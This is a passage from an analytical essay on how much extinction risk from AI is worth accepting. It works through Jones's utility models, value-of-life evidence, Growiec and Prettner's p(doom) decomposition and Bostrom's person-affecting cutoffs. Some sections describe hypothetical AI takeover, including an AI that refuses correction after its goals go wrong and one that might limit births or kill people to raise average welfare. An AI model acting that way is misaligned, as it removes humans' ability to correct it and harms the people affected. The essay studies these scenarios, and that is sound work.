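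Amodei accepts much of this. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his own list of obstacles: data, "the speed of the physical world" and the complexity of biology. The main disagreement is over how far a much more capable AI could get around them. An AI able to threaten everyone's life would be far more capable than the drug-design tools of 2026, so their record is weak evidence of what it could eventually cure. The record is better evidence of how quickly cures could arrive, because greater intelligence does not make a patient's body respond faster. Proving that a drug slows ageing would take especially long, since researchers might have to wait decades to count the deaths it prevented.

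### Smaller gains, later gains and losses

The evidence so far makes a small fall in mortality more plausible than a halving. If AI lowered mortality from 1% to 0.9% a year, it would prevent about 8 million deaths a year in today's population and, in Jones's model, raise life expectancy from 100 to 111 years. The table gives the cutoffs with 10% growth. The rows for 0.9% and 1.1%, and the last column, come from putting new values into his formula.

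| Yearly mortality with AI | Life expectancy | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% | 25% |
| 0.9% | 111 | 40% | 9.7% | 6.8% | 5% |
| 1.0% | 100 | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 1.1% | 91 | 30% | 0.02% | refuse | refuse |

For γ = 2 or 3, each tenth of a percentage point off mortality adds about five percentage points to the acceptable risk. Even the modest case doubles the acceptable risk at γ = 2 and more than triples it at γ = 3. If the growth and the lower mortality both took 20 years to arrive, the acceptable risk in the modest case would be 5.7% at γ = 2.

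A delay lowers the cutoff by a smaller proportion when the gain is large. If mortality halved and growth rose to 10% only after 20 years, the cutoff would fall from 29.0% to 20.8% at γ = 2. The same delay more than halves the cutoff for growth alone.

The chooser need not be confident of a large gain either. At γ = 2, a one-in-five chance of halving mortality, with no improvement otherwise, gives a cutoff of 10.9%, slightly higher than the cutoff for a certain fall in mortality to 0.9%. Under expected utility, a small chance of many more years is worth as much as a certain gain of a few if the expected discounted years are equal, but someone who puts a diminishing value on extra years would prefer the certain gain.

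Jones's comparison also favours AI by holding mortality without AI at 1% for ever, although ordinary medicine would probably keep improving. Amodei's forecast is about acceleration, so it implies that people would eventually develop the same treatments without AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports his reasoning at Davos that if doubling the lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, AI might do it in five to ten. If mortality halves after ten years with AI and after 100 years without it, the 25% floor drops to 18%. If ordinary medicine needs only 50 years, the floor drops to 12%.

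AI could also raise mortality without killing everyone, for example by helping criminals make diseases or by disabling hospitals and power grids. A permanent rise in annual mortality from 1% to 1.1% would mean about 8 million extra deaths a year. At γ = 2, that would cancel almost all the benefit of 10% growth, and the acceptable risk of extinction would fall to about 1 in 5,000. At γ = 3, the chooser would refuse the AI even if it carried no extinction risk. A chooser with near-logarithmic utility would still accept a 30% risk of extinction.

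## How curved is utility, and whose curvature counts?

If AI brought only faster growth, the decision-maker in Jones's model would accept an extinction risk of about a third with logarithmic utility and about 5% with γ = 2. If AI also lengthened lives, the gap would be smaller but would remain. So it matters which γ describes people better, and economists try to infer it from people's choices about money, time and safety.

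### Saving, work and shares

The CRRA formula predicts how savers react to interest rates. If the return on saving rises by one percentage point, someone with log utility should let their spending grow one point a year faster, and someone with γ = 2 only half a point faster. In 1988 the economist Robert Hall found that American spending hardly reacted, which would put γ at 10 or more. Fatih Guvenen suggested in 2006 that this is because most households own no shares and react very little, while the wealthy minority who do most of the saving react roughly as log utility predicts.

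Estimates of γ based on people's working hours are lower. A lasting pay rise makes each hour of work more rewarding, but it also makes the extra money less valuable. With log utility the two effects cancel and hours stay the same, while with γ = 2 people would work noticeably less. In 2006 Raj Chetty used 33 studies of labour supply to estimate a mean γ of about 1. For γ to exceed 2, pay rises would have to cut hours more sharply than any of those studies found.

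Investment choices suggest more caution. Suppose shares return 5 percentage points a year more than safe bonds, with a standard deviation of 18%. Under the textbook portfolio rule, someone with log utility (γ = 1) would put 154% of their wealth into shares, borrowing to do so, compared with 77% for γ = 2 and 31% for γ = 5. Few households borrow to buy shares and many own none, so either γ is well above 1 or something else puts people off, such as fees or the fear of losing their job just as shares fall.

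Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of consumption and saving. All the studies separate dislike of risk from willingness to shift spending between years, which the CRRA formula treats as a single trait. Publication bias makes the reported estimates too high on average, and modellers assume even higher values. After correcting for the bias, Elminejad and colleagues put the mean at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

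Growiec and Prettner cite Hall, Chetty and Guvenen for their γ range of 0.7 to 2, and treat 1.5 as the realistic case. Chetty's mean is below 1.5, and Hall's result, read as a measure of γ, is far outside the range. The three studies' results differ too much to justify choosing 1.5.

### What people pay to stay alive

The price people put on their own safety offers a second test. In the CRRA model, the dollar value of a year of life is c·v(c), or u(c)/u′(c). Its income elasticity, meaning the percentage by which it rises when consumption rises by 1%, is

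elasticity = γ + 1/v(c)

The γ appears because marginal utility falls by γ% when consumption rises by 1%, and the 1/v(c) appears because the utility of being alive rises a little. With v at 6, the elasticity should be about 1.2 for log utility and 2.2 for γ = 2. If Americans became twice as rich, the value of a statistical life would rise from $10 million to about $22 million with log utility and $43 million with γ = 2.

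Most measured elasticities are lower than either prediction. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses 953 estimates from studies of wages in dangerous jobs and finds an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and about 1.1 elsewhere. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) uses surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety, and finds about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* (VSL is the value of a statistical life) combines 3,870 estimates of both kinds from 49 countries. Its elasticities run from 0.5 to 1.5, with most at or slightly above 1.

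Estimates that follow one country over time are often higher. The OECD cites work by Costa and Kahn that implies 1.5 to 2.0 for the United States between 1940 and 1980, and two Chinese surveys eleven years apart that imply 3. But people may also have come to care more about safety for reasons unrelated to income. In Taiwan, a raw estimate of 2 to 5 fell to between 0.65 and 0.91 once researchers accounted for how workers choose their jobs.

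The last column of the table is a calculation, which subtracts 1/6 from each measured elasticity. None of these studies reports it.

| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in dangerous jobs, United States | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Wages in dangerous jobs, other countries | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Surveys, richer countries | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Surveys, poorer countries | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Most OECD estimates | 1.0–1.1 | 0.8–0.9 |
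| United States, 1940–1980 | 1.5–2.0 | 1.3–1.8 |
| China, 2005–2016 | 3 | 2.8 |

An elasticity below 1 is incompatible with any γ of 1 or more. But the low American figure can't hold across the whole range of incomes. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, say that elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 "appear nonsensical" when applied to much poorer populations. On Viscusi and Masterman's figures, an elasticity of 0.52 would make the average value of a statistical life in low-income countries $931,000, or about 1,500 years of income. With an elasticity of 2, it would be about $1,000, less than two years of income. An elasticity of 1 gives $107,000, which is much more plausible. So γ = 2 is a poor fit for comparisons between poor and rich countries.

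Taken literally, though, an elasticity of exactly 1 implies accepting very large extinction risks. It corresponds to a γ of 5/6, which makes a year of life worth six years of consumption however rich people become. In Jones's running-time model, with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, someone with this γ never switches the AI off, even though humanity's chance of survival falls towards zero. In the one-off model, the same person accepts an 80% risk of extinction for 10% growth.

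Several things could explain why the investment evidence gives a higher γ than the value of life does. A household with a mortgage can't easily cut its spending, so it dislikes short-run losses more than being permanently a little poorer. That would make the finance estimates too high for a decision about lasting wealth. The value-of-life estimates are probably too low. Viscusi and Masterman suspect that researchers outside the United States favour results close to American ones, which hides some of the effect of income, though they try to correct for this. Studies also usually measure income instead of consumption. If consumption rises by only 0.8% when income rises by 1%, an income elasticity of 1 becomes a consumption elasticity of 1.25, and the implied γ rises from 0.8 to 1.1.

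On balance, the evidence favours a γ of about 1 at today's incomes, and 2 looks high. But γ could vary with income. Utility could be close to logarithmic between Indian and American incomes and flatten out at 50 times the American average, the level that Jones's decision-maker reaches under log utility. Hardly anyone has lived at that level, and no wage study covers it.

Someone unsure about γ should not just assume the more likely value. Suppose a chooser puts a 90% chance on γ = 2 and a 10% chance on log utility, with both scaled so that an extra dollar is worth the same today. They would then accept a risk of up to 9.7% in exchange for 10% growth, about twice the figure for γ = 2 alone. The log case has this much influence despite its low probability because the gains are so much larger under log utility. This result depends on the choice of scale and on the part of the utility curve that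 nobody has observed, so it may not justify accepting more risk.

### From small risks to large ones

Wages in dangerous jobs reflect risks of around 1 in 10,000, but the AI decision could involve a risk a thousand times larger. The table uses the CRRA formula with v = 6 to show the permanent rise in consumption an average American would need in return for accepting an immediate, one-off chance of death.

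| Chance of death | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% | no amount is enough |

We therefore can't distinguish these three people using data on small risks, and they differ greatly only at risks for which there are no data. Readers can test their own intuitions on the bottom row. Someone who would refuse a 10% chance of dying tomorrow, even for unlimited wealth, has a γ above about 2.5 if the formula describes them at all.

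The formula may not describe them. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, under expected utility theory, mild caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones. Someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. People who refuse the small bet are probably reacting to the loss itself, so we can learn little from their refusal about how curved their utility is over a lifetime.

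Growiec and Prettner call the use of individual risk aversion for decisions about extinction "uncharted territory". They also suggest that people may accept a risk to their own life more readily than the same risk to humanity, because births can replace individuals but not everyone at once. They propose raising the discount rate to address this, but a higher rate makes people in the model care less about the future rather than more about extinction, and it doesn't reliably make the planner more cautious. In their results for 30% growth, raising the rate from 3% to 5% leaves the acceptable risk at about 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and slightly increases it with γ = 2.

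### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses this family of utility functions to compare several possible outcomes of advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. They argue that growth could explode only if this AI also made the main economic and political decisions, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold growth back. People might hand over these decisions voluntarily to save money or keep up with competitors.

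They describe the future as four steps, each with a probability. Transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over (p₂), and its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). If its goals are good at first, it may still refuse correction when circumstances change or people discover a mistake (p₄). Their probability of doom, which covers both extinction and permanent loss of human control, is

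p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They then choose values that roughly match well-known people's published estimates, but warn that the separate values are their own illustrations. The table's last two columns are calculated from those values.

| Probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) | Overall p(doom) | Doom if AI takes over | Chance of a safe takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 75% | 6% |
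| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20% | 65% | 11% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 0.5, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% |

The first three rows have similar headline figures but describe very different gambles. A safe takeover is unlikely in the first but is the most likely outcome in the third.

Even the last row's 2% risk of doom after a takeover exceeds the 0.28% limit of Growiec and Prettner's planner with γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, but is far below the 16% that follows from Jones's value of life.

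Some of the danger may also come later, which makes it easier to accept. If an AI that refuses correction causes extinction 50 years after the takeover, and there is also a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, the planner tolerates a 1.2% chance of the delayed disaster. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 50 is only about 22% of the value of a constant future, so losing it matters less than immediate extinction. If the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never develops the AI. The paper concludes that with γ above 1, society should avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it is almost completely safe.

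Growiec and Prettner's conclusion on spending holds even with log utility. Their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and at least 10% to remove a 1% immediate risk and a 1% risk of disaster 50 years later. They describe current underinvestment in safety as "colossal".

The 87.5% depends less on their unusual value of life than the acceptable risks do. With v = 6, it would still be 80%. The share is high because the planner is giving up part of an income that grows by 30% a year. After 20 years, consumption would be about 400 times today's, so giving up 80% would still leave people with 80 times what they have now. The figure is the most that the planner would pay for complete safety. It can't serve as a budget because it doesn't account for how much safety money can buy. Jones's estimates are a better guide because they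 allow for how well the spending works.

Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and William Nordhaus would dispute the premise that AI will bring large gains, because they expect only small or moderate ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk of extinction below 0.01%. Someone who expects AI to extend lives would object that the welfare comparisons count only consumption and so leave out longer life, the benefit that raises the acceptable risk most.

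### Rich and poor

In Jones's one-off model, as in his running-time model, poorer people should accept more risk because v(c) is lower for them. For 10% growth with γ = 2, his formula gives an acceptable risk of 10% for someone with half the average American's consumption and 2.4% for someone with twice the average. With log utility, acceptable risk varies less with consumption, from 46% for someone with a tenth of the average to 30% for someone with ten times the average.

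This argument works only if the income elasticity is above 1. If it is exactly 1, a year of life is worth the same number of years of consumption to rich and poor, and both should accept the same risk for the same rate of growth. With Viscusi and Masterman's international estimate of 1.1, a year of life is worth a little under four years of income in a typical low-income country and six in the United States. The difference is modest, given that American incomes are about 90 times higher. It also reflects how little money poor people have to spend on safety, so it isn't evidence that their deaths matter less.

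Poor people would gain from AI only if the growth reached them. Growiec and Prettner expect that after full automation people could find work only while their labour was cheaper than machines, and that eventually it would not be. Someone who lives on wages and owns nothing could then end up poorer in a very rich world. Even if their income stayed on its ordinary path, they would get nothing in return for the risk of extinction, so their acceptable risk would be zero. The models avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the average consumption. Giving priority to the worse off would therefore strengthen the case for AI only if the gains were redistributed, perhaps across borders, and nobody has yet agreed to that.

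### Who decides

In practice, a few company executives and political leaders are likely to decide. Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of human potential. Humanity as a whole could then act as if it were much less cautious than the average person, or even as if it liked risk. They cite the leaders' "public appearances and life trajectories" and note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% and continued to build AI.

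Wealth alone should make these people more cautious. With γ = 2, someone with ten times the average American's consumption should accept a risk of only about 0.5% for 10% growth. Executives who knowingly accept more might have a γ near 1, or want things the models leave out, such as a longer life, influence or a place in history. They may also believe that a rival would build the AI anyway, so that stopping would hardly reduce the danger. In that case, their conduct would mostly reflect competition rather than their taste for risk.

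A group of developers can also take a risk that most of its members would reject. Suppose five companies could each build an AI that brings 10% growth and a 15% chance of extinction. Four are run by people with γ = 1.5, whose acceptable risk in Jones's model is about 10%, and one by someone with log utility, who would accept 36%. The four decline, the fifth goes ahead, and everyone faces the 15% risk. The same can happen if all five have the same γ but one of them underestimates the danger. So even a reliable estimate of the average person's γ wouldn't predict what developers will do, unless the cautious majority could stop the others.

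An AI takeover would raise the question again, because the AI would need a rule for adding up people's welfare. Growiec and Prettner show that an AI that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might prefer a small population and could limit births or even kill people to get it. Even an AI that cared about human welfare would therefore weigh some people's interests in ways those people would reject.

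## What follows if only people alive today count?

Jones's planner adds up welfare over all future years, including the welfare of people not yet born. Bostrom counts only people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which was circulating by February 2026. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence gives them more years of life on average than never launching it, if the risk of extinction is below 97%.

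### Forty years against 1,400

The model assumes that, without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is 0.05% to 0.08%. Someone who always faces a risk of 0.07% can expect another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. If a launch kills everyone at once with probability δ, it raises life expectancy when

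(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any δ below 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives people an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years they would otherwise have.

The general version also allows for how good the years are. Let m₀ and m₁ be yearly mortality before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now gives living people more quality-adjusted years than never launching if

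δ < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Once the new lifespan is long, its exact length hardly affects the cutoff, which would still be 90% if success brought 400 years instead of 1,400. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat, and this lowers the cutoff much more. Living 60 more years instead of 40 gives a cutoff of 33%, or 67% if those 60 years are also twice as good.

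So the 97% depends on ending ageing, and IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) points out that Bostrom has no clinical evidence that anyone could live that long. He still called 1,200 to 1,400 years a "quite conservative lower bound" on a podcast in November 2026. In the paper he explains that superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, which a healthy 20-year-old still risks.

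Bostrom's figure of 40 years for life expectancy without the launch may be too low. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely people are to defeat ageing without superintelligence. A 20% chance of doing so in time for people now alive would raise their life expectancy without the launch to 312 years and lower the cutoff for extinction risk from 97% to 78%. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough, or even the clear prospect of one, could justify launching decades later. He says progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

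Others had noticed before 2026 that counting only people alive today favours haste. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, the person-affecting perspective "favors speed" because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. Binder, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found it worrying that actors who care only about their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should.

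### Caution about years of life

The 97% figure is based on valuing a 1,400-year life at exactly 35 times a 40-year life. Anyone who would refuse Bostrom's coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately does not value years this way. Bostrom models such people with a constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) curve, on which the value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years is proportional to x^(1−γ). With his main γ of 0.26, doubling those years makes a life about 1.67 times as good.

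With this change, his chooser launches immediately in fewer cases, waits longer in others, and accepts a somewhat lower risk on the day. He concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture". He tests this in models where the chooser also picks the launch date, but the effect is easier to see in the go or no-go choice. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone knows they will live exactly 40 more years without superintelligence and exactly 1,400 with it. If immediate death has a utility of zero, the cutoff for any curve is

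δ* = 1 − u(40) / u(1,400)

With γ = 0.26 this comes to 93%, and with γ = 0.35, the highest value he tries, to 90%. That agrees with his finding. Now take a chooser with the bounded function

u(T) = 1 − exp(−T/70)

where T is years of remaining life. Utility cannot pass 1, however long the life. Forty years already provide 0.44 and 1,400 years provide practically the whole of it, so the cutoff is 56%. This person would refuse a 60% risk of death even for immortality. The table applies the three curves to a person with 40 years left, for different lifespans after a successful launch.

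| Years left if the launch succeeds | Years valued in proportion | γ = 0.26 | 1 − exp(−T/70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 60 | 33% | 26% | 24% |
| 80 | 50% | 40% | 36% |
| 200 | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 93% | 56% |

The two cautious choosers would give almost the same answers about ordinary lifespans. One would toss the coin if the chance of heads were above 60%, the other if it were above 64%. Their answers differ substantially only for lifespans that nobody has ever had, so the problem is much like the one with consumption fifty times the American average.

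The cutoffs differ even more when a long life is only a possibility. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise brings 60. Someone who values years in proportion would accept an extinction risk of up to 79%, because the small chance of 1,400 years makes up most of the average. With γ = 0.26 the cutoff is 62%, and with the bounded curve it is 30%.

There is little evidence for choosing between the curves. Bostrom relies on work by Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) and by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006). He bases his range for γ on estimates of the exponent, 1 − γ, which usually fall between 0.65 and 0.85. But researchers can only ask about lifespans that people can imagine choosing between, and a curve that fits well over decades may be wrong over centuries.

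He checks his results against an exponential curve and gets broadly similar launch dates. However, he sets its curvature to match γ = 0.26 at about 65 discounted years, which is equivalent to replacing the 70 in the bounded function above with roughly 250. A curve that gentle gives a cutoff of 85% in the simplified choice, so his check covers only a mild version of the attitude that would make the most difference.

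### Discounting does the same work

The bounded curve can reflect discounting instead of caution. Someone who valued every year of life equally, except for discounting later years at 1/70, or about 1.4%, a year, would value T years in exactly the same way. Discounting the later years of one's own life therefore puts a ceiling on how much a longer life can be worth. Bostrom uses discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% in his timing models but doesn't report how they affect the go or no-go cutoff. The table shows the cutoffs calculated from his mortality rates.

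| Discount rate | Years valued in proportion | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.26, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% | 61% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% | 55% |

The famous 97% cutoff stays high under his version of risk aversion alone, but discounting at his middle rate of 3% lowers it to 44%, and adding risk aversion then lowers it by another nine points. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so most of the 1,400 years add little.

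People disagree about whether to discount their own later years at all, since the model already accounts separately for the chance of dying before reaching them. But even the lowest figure in the table is 25%, about the same as the floor in Jones's model when AI halves mortality. On most assumptions, counting only living people and expecting an end to ageing leads to accepting very large risks, though the figure is near 97% only if a person's thousandth year matters nearly as much as their next one.

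### The old, the sick and the poor

People have different amounts to lose, so the next table gives the cutoffs for three people who would each live 1,400 more years after a successful launch.

| Years left without superintelligence | Years valued in proportion | γ = 0.26 | 1 − exp(−T/70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (say, aged 80) | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| 40 | 97% | 93% | 56% |
| 60 (say, aged 20) | 96% | 90% | 42% |

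If people value years of life in proportion to their number, old and young nearly agree about how much risk to accept. With the bounded curve, a launch with a 60% risk would be a good bet for the 80-year-old and a terrible one for the 20-year-old.

Bostrom says that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they may not live to see a later one. So should people whose lives are bad now (a low q₀ in the formula). If success added 20 years and gave everyone a good life, someone whose present life is half as good would accept a 67% risk, compared with 33% for someone whose life is already good. This assumes that the benefits would reach them, which readers of the paper have questioned for life extension and others have questioned for economic growth.

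He then adds an argument from prioritarianism, the view, held by many philosophers, that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. This differs from diminishing utility, the idea that a poor person usually gets more out of $100 than a rich one does. Even if the rich person were out of cash and needed a taxi home, so that both would benefit equally, a prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off, their interests deserve extra weight, and the best launch date for society moves earlier.

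For example, in a society made up of only the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old from the table, both with the bounded curve, a planner who weighs them equally accepts a risk of up to 65%. Giving the older person double weight raises this limit to 72%.

Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but the higher life expectancy in rich countries more than makes up for this.

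It isn't obvious that the old are worse off, though, since they have fewer years ahead but have already had more. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should count against a person. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the younger has a stronger claim, and suggests that if lifespan matters to priority, total lifespan is the better measure. In rich countries that still favours haste, because people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives, while children are likely to pass 80 and will benefit from decades of medical progress. He leaves the answer for poor countries open, since high infant mortality complicates it.

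So far, the worse off have been the people who would fare worst without a launch. But a failed launch would create another worse-off group, people who die as children. A prioritarian could consider each person's whole life instead, for example by adding up the square roots of total lifespans. The cutoff for the 20-year-old, who would otherwise live to 80, then falls from 96% to 87%, and the 80-year-old's falls from 99% to 98%. On this approach, priority for the worse off is a reason for caution, mostly on behalf of the young.

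### The full cup

Some people feel that a person who dies at 30 has missed something that a person who dies at 90 has not. Bostrom calls one version of this the "full cup" view, on which a life fills up at around 70 and further years add little. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, but the cup would still be full at 70.

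The full-cup view would make a much later launch best, as he acknowledges. Centuries of extra life would add little to the value of success. The young would have the stronger claim, because they haven't yet had their 70 years and a risky launch could deprive them of the rest. On an extreme version, a 30-year-old who was sure to reach 70 anyway should accept no risk for a longer life. But if superintelligence made the remaining 40 years twice as good, the same person would accept a 50% risk.

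Bostrom replies that the view is appealing because of what old age is like now. Illness, pain, loneliness and poor prospects make extra years less attractive, and superintelligence might remove all these problems. He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and others who might decide for them underestimated how much they wanted to live, and patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

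The study is good evidence against the idea that life after 70 is worth little. It is much weaker evidence about the value of living for centuries, because the patients were choosing between months. It also gives some reason to doubt Bostrom's assumption that life after a successful launch could be twice as good. A patient who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health values their present life at least 11/12 as much as a healthy one, so health alone would not double its value. Renewed youth in a much richer world might be worth more than the excellent health these patients had in mind.

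His reply also doesn't refute the milder, bounded curve. On that curve, life after 70 is still valuable, but each further 70 years is worth a little over a third as much as the 70 before, so a person can expect to enjoy being 300 and still not want to risk much to get there.

### What the 97% is for

The press soon picked up the figure. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), a Brazilian report from May, explained that, by the paper's logic, building AI would be mathematically justifiable even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100. It also noted that the paper's author does not recommend an immediate launch.

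Bostrom has told critics that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that building superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. The later models add risk aversion, discounting and inequality because the simple one ignores them. This is a fair description of the paper, though he headed his tables of cutoffs "Acceptable AI-risk". He also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. In the same paragraph he says the practical upshot is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it.

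Häggström regards the disclaimers as a "deniability clause". He says anyone who objects that the conclusions are reckless will be told that they are merely what the person-affecting view implies. He calls this a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He thinks philosophers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they leave for later, and he dreads the paper's effect on decision-makers, including Amodei.

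The defence is that philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies without endorsing it. The paper's author had already done so for the impartial view, arguing in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He has said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision. If so, the cutoffs are an input to a decision, and how much they should affect it depends on the weight given to the other theories. The paper would be easier to defend if its conclusion repeated the condition. The conclusion says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and a reader who starts there could easily miss that this holds only if future generations count for nothing.

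### Children, and a world that goes on

Most people care about more than how long they live. Häggström guesses that the average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would not say 95%, or even 1%, but would think the question was crazy. Bostrom notes that what people say they want can differ from what would be best for them, since they may hold different beliefs about the danger, misjudge their own interests or give the answer that sounds respectable. But he also accepts that some people care about future generations for their own sake, which his models leave out.

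They do allow for concern about living relatives, but he argues that its effects roughly cancel out. Grandparents would want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young would want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. With the bounded curve, an 80-year-old who cared as much about a 20-year-old grandchild as about themselves would lower their cutoff from 87% to 65%, and a grandchild who cared as much about the grandparent would raise theirs from 42% to 65%.

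Wanting humanity to continue does not cancel out in this way, because only extinction threatens it. Suppose someone with 40 years left cares as much about humanity's survival as about those 40 years, and expects humanity to survive if nobody launches superintelligence. If they value each extra year equally, their cutoff falls only from 97% to 94%. With γ = 0.26 it falls from 93% to 87%, and with the bounded curve from 56% to 39%.

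Two other doubts about the model can lower the cutoffs by exactly the same amount. One is that only half of the survivors might get the longer life. The other is that failure might be worse than death, since some critics fear that a few people could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else for good. This second doubt has the same effect if failure means 40 years of life as bad as present life is good. Moderate worries like these don't make much difference to someone who values a thousand extra years in full, but each of them does to someone with a ceiling on that value, and their effects add up.

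Some commenters defended the paper against the charge that nobody counts only people alive today. They argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, citing falling birth rates and governments' far greater spending on present citizens than on the distant future. Others said that the person-affecting view isn't selfish, since it requires everyone to care about eight billion strangers. They also worried that if every possible future person counts equally, people alive today hardly matter by comparison.

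Critics answered that governments do plan for nuclear waste and climate change, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Within the model, the critics have the stronger argument. Falling birth rates are evidence that people don't want to create as many descendants as possible, but the cutoffs above fall even for someone who cares no more about humanity than about their own remaining decades.

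### Killing most people to save a few

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. Critics responded by imagining a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average person would live 42 years instead of 40, so the simple model treats this launch exactly like a gamble with a 97% risk of extinction. Almost everyone would regard the certain launch as monstrous. Yet if humanity's survival matters even a little, it is in one way better than the gamble, because the roughly 240 million survivors would be enough to begin again.

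The author replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, even if the expected deaths are the same. The author added that the certain bargain would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate.

Both replies rely on considerations that the model leaves out, which supports the critics' main point that a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch. The distinction between killing and letting die gives only limited support to the people who would build the system, because they would be imposing the risk on everyone else, much as a surgeon imposes a risk on a patient by performing an operation with a 97% chance of killing them.

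Häggström demands majority consent as a compromise, because he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He also concedes that paternalism can sometimes be justified, but not when it means giving people a chance of radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone. If people voted only according to the cutoffs above, the view of the person of median age would decide a simple majority vote. That person has about 40 years left and, with the bounded curve, would accept a risk of 56%. Younger people, who have the most years to lose, would be outvoted, and young children would have no vote.

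## What changes when future generations count?

Future people would have no vote either, and there may be far more of them than of us. Counting them equally with people alive today makes extinction much worse and a delay much less harmful.

### Ten million years of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. If simulated minds count as people, and computers built around the stars could run them, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

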